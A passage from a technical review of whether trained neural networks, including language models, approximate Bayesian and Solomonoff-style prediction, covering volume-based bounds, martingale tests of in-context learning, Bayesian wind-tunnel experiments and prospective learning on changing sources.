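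*Almost Bayesian* (2025) compared trained networks with Langevin samples, which approximate the Bayesian posterior, on the toy problem of classifying points from two interlocking crescents. Gradient descent favoured one cluster of solutions more than the approximate posterior did. The two distributions nearly agreed after tempering, a correction that flattens or sharpens a distribution. But the researchers chose the strength of the tempering to fit the gradient-descent results, so the agreement is less impressive.

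The evidence is thinner for transformers. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of when attention models acquire components that copy earlier symbols. Models trained with Adam agreed with the theory, but only after the researchers discarded runs that got stuck in poor minima. An exact posterior cannot get stuck, so excluding those runs leaves one of the main ways training could differ from it untested.

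Results can also depend on the optimiser, even when the explicit preference for short descriptions is the same. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) trained transformers on parity by minimising the combined description length of the network and the data. Adam reached 60.4% accuracy and plain gradient descent 49.6%, which is no better than guessing.

Nobody appears to have repeated the function-by-function count on a transformer. Doing so would take a lot of compute, because doubling the number of test examples roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

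### Volume in place of program length

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) asks what exact Bayesian learning over a network's parameters would guarantee, setting aside how to carry it out. The prior is uniform over a large cube of parameter settings. For each input, the learner predicts a yes-or-no label by averaging the predictions of all settings, weighted by their current probabilities. It updates those probabilities once it sees the label.

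Pick any setting w* that predicts well, and a tolerance ε. Let V be the share of the cube in which the log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those of w*, for every possible input and label. After N labels, the learner's expected total log loss is at most

log₂(1/V) + Nε + the expected total log loss of w*

The proof reuses the dominance argument. Settings near w* have total prior probability V, and each assigns the observed labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does.

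The first term, which replaces K, is the number of bits needed to locate w* in parameter space with enough precision. Suppose a network's output depends on only 100 of its parameters, and each must lie within a fraction ε of its range. Then V is ε^100, however many other parameters there are. With 10,000 labels, the best choice of ε is about 0.014, which gives about 610 bits for the location and 144 for the tolerance. With a million labels, the sum rises from about 760 to 1,420 bits, because more data make greater precision worthwhile. This limit grows by 100 bits each time the data double, whereas Solomonoff's stays at K.

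Volume can take the place of program length. In Hutter's count of equally long programs, simple strings get more weight because a short program leaves the remaining bits free to vary. Parameters that have no effect on a network's output enlarge the volume V in the same way.

The bound does not require independent data, so an animal classifier could learn from outdoor photographs and then classify indoor ones. However, the settings counted in V must agree with w* on every input that might come up, which makes V smaller. The guarantee also applies to a learner that keeps receiving correct labels. If "look for grass" fits the outdoor photographs as well as a rule about the animal does, the learner may make mistakes indoors until new labels rule out "look for grass".

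Madhow and Wang (2026) show in *Deep lifts* where free volume comes from in ordinary ReLU networks. Suppose a network 10 units wide explains the data, and we embed it in one 1,000 units wide. Strongly negative biases can keep the other 990 units in each layer at zero. The weights leaving those units multiply zero, so they can take any value. Only the weights leaving the 10 active units, about 1% of the total, have to stay in a narrow range.

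Madhow and Wang use this to prove that a network drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data will probably predict new data well, given enough examples drawn independently from one distribution. The number of examples required grows with the small network's width times the large one's, whereas a bound based on counting all the weights would grow with the square of the large width. Specifying a small network still takes more bits than under Solomonoff's prior, because the number of bits increases with the width of the large network. The theorem also allows for wrong labels, but its bound on the error rate is then at least about the share of wrong labels times the width, so for a network 1,000 units wide the bound is useful only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

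Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure such volumes. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance that random initial parameters would produce nearly the same predictions as the trained model. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, more than the roughly one billion needed to store 31 million parameters at 32 bits each. The description length is therefore probably a large overestimate, as expected from a method that tends to underestimate volume. Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. An image classifier they had trained to generalise badly had a smaller estimated volume than a normal one.

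Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. They prefer the weaker hypothesis that the chance of ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's share of the prior. Under this hypothesis, training could still favour functions with large volumes, regardless of how noise affects training within each region.

### Translating between networks and programs

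A volume-based bound resembles Solomonoff's guarantee only if functions with short programs occupy large volumes. Bushnaq splits this condition into two conjectures, both about a universal machine with fixed limits on time and memory.

Bushnaq's first conjecture is that Bayesian learning over the machine's programs predicts about as well as any parameter setting of a given network. The extra prediction error would be the number of bits needed to locate the setting, plus the length of a program that describes the architecture, plus small precision errors. He expects something like this to be true because a machine with enough time and memory can simulate the network.

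The second conjecture, the converse of the first, is that Bayesian learning over the network's parameters would predict about as well as any program the machine can run. Its extra loss, in bits, would be at most the program's length plus a fixed number of bits for building the machine inside the network. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with networks would change little more than replacing one reference machine with another.

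Bushnaq expects the second conjecture to fail for architectures in general. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and most such families cannot simulate a universal machine. Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps can, but he has not proved the conjecture for those transformers either. The difficulty is keeping unused parameters, whatever their values, from disturbing the computation. His attempts multiply the program's length by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 2 would reduce the weight of a 1,000-bit program from 2^−1,000 to 2^−2,000, and no single constant could offset such losses for all programs.

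Madhow and Wang's construction has a similar drawback, since it must restrict the weights from active units to silent ones. Musat had difficulty getting a simplicity prior from random looped transformers, which also counts against the second conjecture.

In *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch, Bushnaq hoped to prove that Bayesian learning on transformers is a form of bounded Solomonoff induction. He described gradient descent as an approximation to Bayesian learning that takes less compute, and cited parity as a function that only Bayesian learning can learn. A commenter on the post objects that the link to program length is not automatic, because dominance holds for any positive prior weights, as Sterkenburg also stresses. If the parameters are continuous, the main part of the excess loss grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, at a rate that depends on the shape of the parameter space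 around the best settings. This objection seems right, and the second conjecture is the missing step.

### One network and a mixture of many

Even if gradient descent sampled perfectly from the posterior, each training run would produce only one sample, but Bushnaq's bound applies to the average over all settings.

After the first 1 in the toy example with three hypotheses, a learner that samples a single hypothesis from the posterior has a 2/7 chance of choosing the alternating one, which assigns probability zero to another 1. A learner that keeps only the most probable hypothesis, "always 1", assigns probability zero to the next symbol being 0, which has probability 5/14 under the mixture. Both learners have infinite expected log loss.

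Networks seldom give a symbol a probability of exactly zero, but their regret can still be much larger than a Bayesian mixture's. Suppose two functions are equally probable after training, and for each of the next 1,000 symbols, one assigns probability 0.99 to a 1 and the other assigns 0.01. If one of them is the true source, the mixture's regret is at most one bit, because updating soon shifts most of its weight to that function. A frozen network that computes the wrong function has an expected regret of about 6,500 bits.

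A single sample from the posterior keeps some of the prior's preference for large volumes. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* points out that posterior sampling selects a minimum with probability proportional to the evidence for it, which depends on the minimum's width as well as its depth. A sampled parameter setting therefore often does better on new data than the setting with the lowest training loss.

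Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gives a rough mixture, but it covers only hypotheses that are already fairly probable. If a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 2^−20, the chance that it appears among 100 samples is about 1 in 10,000. Solomonoff's predictor always keeps such a hypothesis in its mixture, so later data can raise its weight. Collecting many more samples takes a lot of computation. Mandt and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, samplers based on stochastic gradients produce at most one useful sample per pass through the data, and those samples would all come from the same bowl-shaped region of the loss.

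However, a single network can compute a mixture itself. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM that did this approximately for coins of unknown bias. That mixture covers only the sources the network learned to handle in training and leaves out all the other predictors that would have fitted the training data equally well.

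## Tests of whether trained models update as Bayesians in context

Ortega and colleagues could compare their LSTM with the exact Bayesian answer because they had chosen the coins it trained on. Nobody knows what prior a large language model has acquired from text, so nobody can calculate what it should predict after ten tosses of a coin. But some patterns of forecasts are wrong under every prior, so researchers can look for these without knowing the model's prior.

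### A test that needs no prior

Take again the coin that landed heads 7 times and tails 3 times, for which a uniform prior over the bias gives another head a probability of 2/3. If the next toss is a head, the forecast for the toss after it rises to (8 + 1) / (11 + 2), or 9/13. If it is a tail, the forecast falls to 8/13. Weighted by the probabilities of a head and a tail, the average is

2/3 · 9/13 + 1/3 · 8/13 = 2/3

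Each toss moves the forecast, but the rises and falls cancel on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

A different prior would change the forecasts, but the average of the two later ones would still match the forecast for toss 11. That average is the probability, given the first ten tosses, that toss 12 will be a head. Toss 12 is exactly as likely to be a head as toss 11 if the order of the tosses doesn't matter, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Bruno de Finetti proved that any predictor that treats an endless sequence of tosses as exchangeable makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with some prior over coins.

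Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3 now, 0.8 after another head and 0.6 after a tail. It fails the test because its average forecast after one more toss, weighted by its own current prediction, is 0.73 rather than 2/3. Feeding it a toss sampled from its own predictions would therefore raise its forecast on average, even though an invented toss contains no information about the coin.

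Passing the test does not show that a predictor learns from the data, since one that always gives heads a probability of 2/3 also passes. A predictor can also fail because it reasonably allows for sources in which order matters. Solomonoff's predictor, for example, expects more alternation after ten alternating tosses, but not after most other arrangements of five heads and five tails. The test is therefore fair only when the predictor has good reason to treat the data as exchangeable.

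### Failures in language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a drug company that has results for half of its 100 trial patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last, even though the design of the trial makes the order irrelevant.

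They ran three simpler experiments on Llama 2 and Mistral (7 billion parameters each), two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some of the tests, GPT-4. The data were coin tosses with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, numbers drawn from a bell curve, or short texts that recorded whether a patient had a symptom and a disease. They told the models in the prompt that the samples were independent and came from one distribution. In the main coin experiment, they gave the model 50 tosses, had it generate 25 or 100 more, and repeated this 200 times.

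One statistic compares the average of the first half of the generated values with that of the second half, and the expected difference is zero under the martingale property. Another measures whether a generated value is more closely related to the value right after it than to one several steps later, which should not happen if order is irrelevant. The researchers ran an exact Bayesian predictor through the same procedure and recorded the range containing 95% of its results. In one setting, replacing the predictor's uniform prior with a very different one moved this range by only about 0.0001, so the comparison hardly depended on the prior.

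Most models stayed within the Bayesian range when they generated 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more fell outside it when they generated 100. On the bell-curve data, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian forecasts in some other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the medical texts.

A third statistic measures how much the generated sequences differ from one another, which indicates how uncertain the model is about the coin. For a Bayesian, this spread halves when the number of observed tosses quadruples. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

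Falck and colleagues tried to be lenient by discarding outlying sequences and by keeping the generated ones fairly short, since small lapses add up. If each generated value has a 1% chance of a lapse, 63% of sequences of 100 values contain at least one. They conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. That conclusion is fair for these models and the strict form of the hypothesis. But the statistics do not measure how many bits of log loss the violations cause, so a model could clearly fail the tests and still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian. The models also date from 2020 to 2023, and far stronger ones have since replaced them.

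### Bayesian only at the optimum

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* argues that these failures do not invalidate the theory, because its guarantee of Bayesian forecasts applies only to a network that minimizes the expected log loss. The review interprets the failures as a sign of how far real networks are from that minimum.

This is a correct reading of the theorem, but no failure can count against the theory if every failure is attributed to the gap. Adding the prediction that violations shrink as networks improve would make the reply testable. Researchers could train increasingly large networks on the same text, with no further tuning, and track both their log loss on lists of exchangeable data and their martingale violations. If the loss levelled off while the violations stayed large, the theoretical optimum would be a poor guide to the networks people can train.

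The failures could have causes other than an imperfect fit. Text from the web contains lists that drift and made-up coin tosses, in which people tend to alternate heads and tails too often. The ideal predictor for such text is a mixture that includes these sources, so it might violate the martingale property too, unless it gave full weight to the prompt's statement that the samples were independent.

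Instruction tuning is another possible explanation. In this later stage of training, developers teach a model to follow requests rather than to predict web text, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the resulting model. Falck and colleagues suggest this may be one reason GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on coin tosses. Instruction tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 was also the only model to pass the main bell-curve test.

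### Small networks with known answers

When researchers choose the training distribution, they can compute the exact posterior and measure a network's error in bits. We have already seen transformers match context tree weighting in such tests. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built several of these tests, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels.

In one test, each sequence uses a new secret code that gives each of 20 symbols its own replacement, and reveals the code one symbol at a time. After seven symbols, 13 replacements remain, and the Bayesian forecast gives each a probability of 1/13. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes, so the network cannot memorise them. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters produced forecasts whose entropy differed from the Bayesian value by 0.003 bits on average.

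In another, a hidden process moves at random among five states, and each state emits symbols with its own probabilities. The sequence begins with a description of these probabilities, and the network has to infer from the symbols which state the process is likely to be in. At the training length of 20 symbols, the transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits. At 50 symbols it was 0.029 bits, nearly 400 times larger. Agarwal and colleagues note that the error grows smoothly, with no jump at the training length, and take this as strong evidence that the network learned a general procedure. The error at 50 symbols is still small, but an exact procedure would not get worse with length.

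The architecture affects which kinds of updating a network can learn. An LSTM did as well as a transformer on the secret codes, where it needs to remember only which replacements have appeared. On the hidden process, its error was 0.41 bits, about the same as for a network with no attention or memory. Mamba, a newer recurrent design that uses the current input to decide what to keep in memory, had an error of 0.024 bits there, compared with 0.049 bits for a transformer of similar size. But Mamba learned to look up an item from earlier in the sequence more slowly and less reliably than the transformer.

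These results show that gradient descent can produce nearly exact Bayesian forecasts, but the tasks leave out much of what Solomonoff's predictor does. For the secret codes, Bayes' rule amounts to ruling out the replacements already used, and for the hidden process, the network receives the source's rules in advance. Neither task requires the network to weigh different kinds of source against each other, and Agarwal and colleagues say that their claim does not extend to that.

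### How many tasks the network trained on

In these experiments, every training sequence came from a new source. Real training data come from a limited number of sources, so a network can learn either of two priors. Suppose it trains on sequences from only two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 drawn at random from all possible biases. A memorising predictor has a prior that includes only those two biases. After 7 heads and 3 tails, it gives another head a probability of 0.80. A generalising predictor has a prior that covers every possible bias, and it gives 2/3. The memorising predictor has the lower expected loss on the training distribution, but it can never learn that a new coin has a bias of 0.6.

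Raventós and colleagues studied this choice in 2023 with transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their context. They found that networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, while networks trained on more than a certain number behaved like the generalising one. They called the second behaviour non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the tasks the networks trained on.

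Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced the pattern in regression, in a classification task and with urns of coloured balls. They object to the label "non-Bayesian", because the generalising predictor is exactly Bayesian if its prior is the wider distribution that the training tasks came from. This part of the dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian is about words, since both sides describe the same forecasts and differ over which prior to compare them with.

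The amount of training matters as well. At moderate numbers of tasks, a network first generalises and later switches to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues model its forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. To estimate complexity, they compressed the code and data that each predictor needs, then raised the result to a power β. Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. As N grows, the loss term overtakes it. With more training tasks, the memorising predictor needs a longer description and has less of an advantage in loss, so the switch comes later. Wider networks switched to memorising more readily.

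With only α, β and γ fitted to the data, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, with an average R² of 0.97 in regression, for example. The fit is good evidence that the networks trade loss against some kind of complexity. It is weaker evidence that they measure complexity by program length, because the memorising predictor has to store every training task and would be more complex on almost any measure.

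These results complicate the reply to Falck and colleagues for a developer who wants good predictions on new tasks. With a finite set of training tasks, the optimal predictor on those tasks is the one that memorises them, so a network that gets closer to the optimum can get worse at other tasks. Raventós and colleagues believed that with enough training tasks, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks still drifted slowly towards memorising, at least with the urns, although their formula implies that this could take arbitrarily long if the two predictors make nearly the same forecasts.

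### Coherent but wrong, accurate but incoherent

The martingale test does not distinguish good priors from bad ones. The memorising and generalising predictors are both exact Bayesians, so both pass it perfectly. But on a new coin with a bias of 0.6, the memorising predictor settles on a forecast of 0.8 and then loses 0.15 bits per toss more than a predictor that knows the bias, while the generalising predictor's extra loss per toss shrinks to zero.

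A network halfway between the memorising and generalising predictors does not update as a Bayesian, because in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues its weights on the two depend on training but not on the context. A true Bayesian mixture would shift its weight to the generalising predictor as tosses of the new coin arrived, and would lose at most one bit more than that predictor in total. A blend with fixed weights of one half settles on a forecast of 0.7 and loses 0.03 bits per toss, which is worse than the true mixture but much better than the memorising predictor, even though the memorising predictor is perfectly coherent.

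The blend also fails the martingale test. After 30 heads in 50 tosses, it gives another head a probability of about 70%. If it then generates tosses from its own forecasts, about 70% are heads at first, which raises the generalising half's forecast. The blend's average forecast rises to about 72% after 25 generated tosses and 74% after 100. Falck and colleagues similarly found that violations on coin tosses became more common in longer sequences, though accumulated lapses would produce the same pattern. The example also goes beyond the published evidence, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from training tasks.

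### Preferring the simpler of two explanations

Researchers can also test whether a network favours the simpler of two hypotheses when both fit the context. Bayes' rule can produce this preference even if the prior does not favour simplicity. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, give an example with the numbers 0 to 15 arranged in a circle. A function sends each number to a different one of the 16. With probability 1/2 it is a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number, and otherwise it can be any one-to-one function. There are 16 rotations and about 2 × 10^13 one-to-one functions.

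Suppose the first observation is that 3 goes to 8. Both classes give this a probability of 1/16, so the odds stay even. If 4 then goes to 9, a rotation predicts this with certainty, while the larger class spreads its probability over the 15 remaining numbers. The odds become 15 to 1 in favour of a rotation. A third pair that fits raises the odds to 210 to 1, a probability of 99.5%. The two classes started with equal weight, so the preference comes entirely from the smaller class making more specific predictions. Solomonoff's prior adds a preference for short programs to this effect.

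*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers on sequences in which the next symbol depends on either the last symbol or the last three. A source of the second kind can ignore the two older symbols, so a sequence from the simpler kind fits both hypotheses. The training data contained equal numbers of each kind of sequence. On new sequences, the trained network used statistics of the last symbol when those were sufficient and statistics of the last three when they were not. The researchers found the same preference for the simpler sufficient hypothesis in linear regression and with artificial grammars.

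In another test, GPT-4 was given examples in which the answer was both a copy of the first bit and the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. On new inputs where the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 consistently copied the first bit. This is weak evidence for a preference for short programs, because copying is far more common in text than taking the majority of three particular bits. Copying also depends on one bit rather than three, and transformers are biased towards functions of fewer bits for reasons unrelated to program length. A more informative test would use examples that fit both parity and a rule that has a longer program but is easier for transformers to learn.

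Elmoznino and colleagues offer a general reason to expect simple hypotheses in context. Training scores a network on each symbol before it has seen that symbol, so the network gains nothing by fitting the earlier part of the context with an elaborate rule that fails on the next example. Total log loss is also a code length, and decoding requires the network. If T is the learning procedure stored in the network, then apart from a small overhead,

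total log loss + K(T) ≥ K(dataset)

A procedure that compresses many different datasets well has to find their regularities quickly, and simpler regularities usually take less data to find. But training minimises only the first term, so nothing in the objective keeps T short, and a large network can store many special rules. Elmoznino and colleagues found that current methods can underfit and fail on new kinds of task. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites a related finding by Yadlowsky and colleagues that their transformers could pick the right class of function from the context, but only among classes they had trained on.

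### Short rules that networks miss

Even training on a class of functions is not always enough to make a network update as a Bayesian in context. Dalal and colleagues trained transformers with 2.8 million parameters on several versions of their task. In each version, half of the sequences came from a special class. In some versions the symbols always kept their meanings, and in others they were relabelled at random in every sequence. For rotations, each relabelled sequence began with a key that gave the new order of the symbols. The table shows the average difference in entropy between the networks' forecasts and the exact Bayesian ones.

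| Special class | Fixed meanings | New labels in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the numbers in pairs | 0.011 bits | 0.009 bits |
| Adding a fixed amount | 0.12 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Multiplying by a fixed amount | 0.03 bits | 1.17 bits |
| Multiplying and then adding | 1.11 bits | Not reported |

The networks handled swaps almost perfectly under either labelling. In a swap, if 3 goes to 8, then 8 must go to 3, and a transformer can use this by looking up where the current symbol appeared before. The networks did much worse on the two arithmetic classes after relabelling. For rotations, a network with 316 million parameters did hardly better than the smallest one, at 1.17 bits. A separate network learned to read the key with 100% accuracy, but when it had to read the key and then add, accuracy reached only 18.6%.

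The last row bears most directly on simplicity priors. Functions that multiply by one number and add another, modulo 17, have very short programs, and there are only 272 of them. After four matching pairs, an exact Bayesian would be more than 99% sure of this class. The networks barely distinguished this class from arbitrary functions, although it made up half of their training data, and increasing their size to 25 million parameters did not help. As with parity, gradient descent had trouble finding a rule that has a short program. The experiments did not include the longer training or the gradual introduction of hard cases that had helped with rotations, so better training might still succeed.

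### Newer language models

Dalal and colleagues also gave the swapping task to five commercial models, without training them on it. The entropy of the models' forecasts differed from the Bayesian value by an average of 0.55 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.60 bits for GPT-4o and 0.83 bits for GPT-4.1, and by more for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The models generally became more certain as evidence accumulated, as a Bayesian would. But the probability of a swap implied by their forecasts was off by an average of 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.004 for the small transformer trained on the task.

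The measurements are rough because the researchers could see only the five most probable answers from the OpenAI models and drew only 20 samples per question from the others. A more basic problem is that the Bayesian benchmark assumes a prior probability of 1/2 that the function swaps numbers in pairs, while the models were told only that the function was one-to-one. In one of the paper's examples, five observations, two of which test the pattern directly, raise that probability from 50% to 99.6%. A Bayesian who started at 1 in 1,000 would reach only about 20% on the same evidence, and would be badly wrong by this benchmark despite updating perfectly. A martingale test on the same pairs would avoid the problem because it does not require an agreed prior.

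In another experiment, three of the models were prompted to reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o then answered correctly 9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 7.5%, while random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. GPT-4o's immediate forecasts were right 21.4% of the time. Its written reasoning included the rule that each number could appear only once but not the swapping pattern, which clearly influenced its immediate forecasts. The comparison uses a single prompt and models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones. But current models often reason at length before they answer, so a test of their immediate forecasts may not show how they handle evidence when they reason first.

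## Prediction when the world keeps changing

Most of the tests described so far used sources whose rules stay fixed. Solomonoff's guarantee also covers sources that change, because its proof doesn't assume stationarity. Meulemans and colleagues question whether ordinary training gives a network anything comparable, since developers train it on separate episodes rather than one continuous history, then freeze or fine-tune it.

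Meulemans and colleagues call learning retrospective if it fits past data on the assumption that the future will be similar, and prospective if it relies on a forecast of how the future will differ. Standard reinforcement learning is retrospective, because it repeats the actions that earned rewards before. Developers often initialise the policy from a network that already predicts well, but they don't use that network to forecast what will change. An agent that plans with a learned model of the world can also be retrospective, if the model fits the recent past too closely. The Future Learning Collective had conjectured in *Prospective Learning* (2022) that some sequences of tasks can be learned only prospectively.

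### A coin on a schedule

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 for 20 tosses, then with probability 0.1 for the next 20, and keeps alternating. The table compares four ways of predicting the tosses.

| Predictor | Long-run loss per toss |
|---|---|
| Estimates one fixed bias from all the tosses so far | About 1 bit |
| Keeps a running average and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new toss | More than 0.9 bits |
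| Knows both biases and expects a switch with probability 1/20 at every toss | At most 0.76 bits |
| Knows both biases and the schedule | 0.47 bits |

Half of the tosses are heads, so the first predictor settles on 1/2. The running average follows the coin but stays on the wrong side of 1/2 for about six tosses after each switch. The third predictor is a Bayesian mixture over every possible series of switches. In each stretch of 20 tosses, the true series has one switch (probability 1/20) and 19 tosses without one (probability 19/20 each). This adds at most 5.7 bits to the mixture's loss, or 0.29 bits per toss. The mixture incurs this extra loss again at every switch, however regular the switches are, because none of its hypotheses is a rule for when they happen.

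Solomonoff's mixture does contain the schedule. If the schedule takes 30 more bits to describe than a fixed bias, it becomes the more probable of the two within about a hundred tosses. The schedule helps most with distant forecasts. After toss 100, only the predictor that uses it can predict which way the coin will be biased at toss 130.

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that a learner that sees only past data cannot consistently anticipate a jump that is independent of those data. If the coin really did switch at random, with probability 1/20 at each toss, no predictor could do better on average than the third predictor. Other changes are predictable only a short way ahead. If each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.1, the best guess is wrong 10% of the time for the next symbol, but 45% of the time for the symbol ten steps ahead.

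### Learning the schedule from data

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, turned this idea into a formal definition. At time t, the learner has to commit to a series h of predictors, one for every future step. Its prospective risk is the expected average error of that series over the whole future:

R(h) = E[ lim sup (1/τ) · Σ loss(h_s(x_s), y_s) | data up to t ]

Here x_s is the input at step s and y_s is the correct answer. The sum runs over the τ steps after t, and τ grows without limit. This test is harder than the usual one for Solomonoff's predictor, because the learner cannot revise its predictors as new data arrive.

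De Silva and colleagues study a method that tries many candidate series of predictors, with one predictor for each time step, and keeps the series with the lowest error on past data. They prove that the method's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk under two conditions. First, the set of candidates, which grows over time, must eventually include series that are nearly optimal. Second, the candidates' past errors must become a reliable guide to their future errors. A method that ignores time and uses the same predictor at every step does no better than chance on some processes, even with unlimited data. On others, it beats chance but never approaches the lowest achievable risk. Ignoring time does no harm if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

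A further theorem shows that one can meet both conditions for any finite family of processes, provided that some countable set of series contains nearly optimal ones. The result applies broadly because the set of all computable series is countable. But how quickly the set of candidates may grow depends on the family, and the theorem gives no bound on how much data the method needs. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, handles every computable source at once and has an explicit error bound.

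In experiments, De Silva and colleagues gave a neural network the time as an extra input. In one test, the network had to report the sign of a number, and the correct answer flipped every 20 steps. In others, it classified handwritten digits or small photographs while the labelling scheme changed every 10 steps, cycling through four schemes. With time as an input, the networks' risk approached the lowest achievable level. Three methods that did not use time did far worse, including two designed for data that arrive in a stream. The comparison favoured the networks given the time, because the other methods had to use a single predictor for the entire future, and a network whose only input is the number cannot detect whether the answer has flipped.

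How the researchers encoded time also mattered a lot. They gave the networks the sines and cosines of πt, πt/2, πt/3 and so on up to πt/25, where t is the time. These waves repeat every 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. Both schedules above repeat every 40 steps, so one pair of waves had exactly the right period. The networks performed poorly on the digits when the researchers tried the slower waves that the original transformer used to encode position.

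Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* by comparing the waves with an encoding made of powers of t, on one task that alternated and one that drifted steadily. The waves worked best on the alternating task, where the powers failed, but the powers worked best on the drifting one. The encoding therefore acts as a prior over kinds of change, which the researcher has to choose in advance. Solomonoff's prior would give substantial weight to both kinds, since both have short programs, and updating on the data would then shift weight toward the kind that predicted it better.

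The same group has since extended the theory to agents. In *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) placed an agent on a track of seven cells, where food appeared at two of them on a fixed schedule and then decayed. The agent lived a single life with no resets. It learned to forage orders of magnitude faster than standard reinforcement learning algorithms, including ones that were also given the time. The theorem again guarantees only eventual success, and the paper lists the amount of data required as an open problem.

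De Silva and colleagues also tested two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama and Gemma. They described the type of process in the prompt, showed up to 100 outcomes, and asked for the 20 most likely next outcomes. More data did not improve the answers, even for a coin with a fixed bias. The researchers say this does not settle whether language models can learn prospectively. The question was also strange, because the most likely continuation for a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads is 20 heads in a row. A model that wrote realistic tosses instead would be wrong 18% of the time rather than 10%. Both models are now far behind the best ones, some of which would reason about the schedule before answering.

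### Switching coins with a known best predictor

For some switching sources, researchers can compute the exact Bayesian forecast and compare a network's forecast with it. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) meta-trained several types of network on sequences of 256 coin tosses. In each sequence, the coin's bias changed abruptly at times that the network had to infer from the tosses.

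One of their sources follows the prior of an algorithm called partition tree weighting. With probability 1/2, the coin switches exactly halfway through the sequence. If it does, each half has the same chance of a switch at its own midpoint, and so on down to single tosses. A lone switch at the midpoint has a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits. A switch right after the first toss takes 15 bits, because the algorithm can represent it only by adding seven more switches later. This structure lets the algorithm quickly compute an exact mixture over a vast number of possible histories. A second algorithm, called LIN, averages over all possible sets of switching times but takes longer to run.

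The best training runs of nearly every architecture came close to the exact predictor on both sources. Simple recurrent networks did slightly worse on the first. On LIN's source, every network matched the exact algorithm from every random start. When the coin switched at regular intervals, the networks did as well as a predictor that was given the switching times.

When the coin switched at regular intervals, the networks' predictions were fully prospective, but the interval was the same in every training sequence. The networks could therefore store the schedule in their parameters instead of inferring it from the context. A network that has learned to expect a switch every 20 tosses may predict poorly when the coin switches every 23.

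Genewein and colleagues also took networks trained on the first source and tested them on coins that switched at other random times. The networks did slightly better than the exact algorithm for their training source, and those that had matched that algorithm most closely tended to be the least robust. The networks had learned a specific prior over when changes happen, and matching that prior more closely helped only when it was right.

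By 2026, networks in this line of work had matched exact Bayesian predictors on several kinds of source, but there was still no guarantee that they would do so on unfamiliar ones. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* stresses that a network may deviate arbitrarily from the Bayesian predictor outside its training distribution, where its behaviour depends on its architecture.

### Sequences longer than those in training

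A single long history soon leaves the training distribution simply by being long, and the meta-training theorem then no longer applies.

Transformers can fail on sequences longer than those in training partly because of how they represent order. Attention alone does not distinguish earlier symbols from later ones, so designers add a code for each position. A network trained on sequences of 256 symbols never learns how to respond to the code for position 257. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, this probably explains why transformers that had matched context tree weighting failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols. Genewein and colleagues got their best results by replacing codes for absolute position with codes for the distance between two symbols. But longer sequences also contain distances that never occurred in training.

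Recurrent networks need no position codes, but a long sequence can push their memory into states it never reached in training. A network that has learned to count heads in sequences of 256 tosses has never stored a count of 600. Training does not penalise a memory that saturates above 256, or one that accumulates small errors that matter only in longer sequences.

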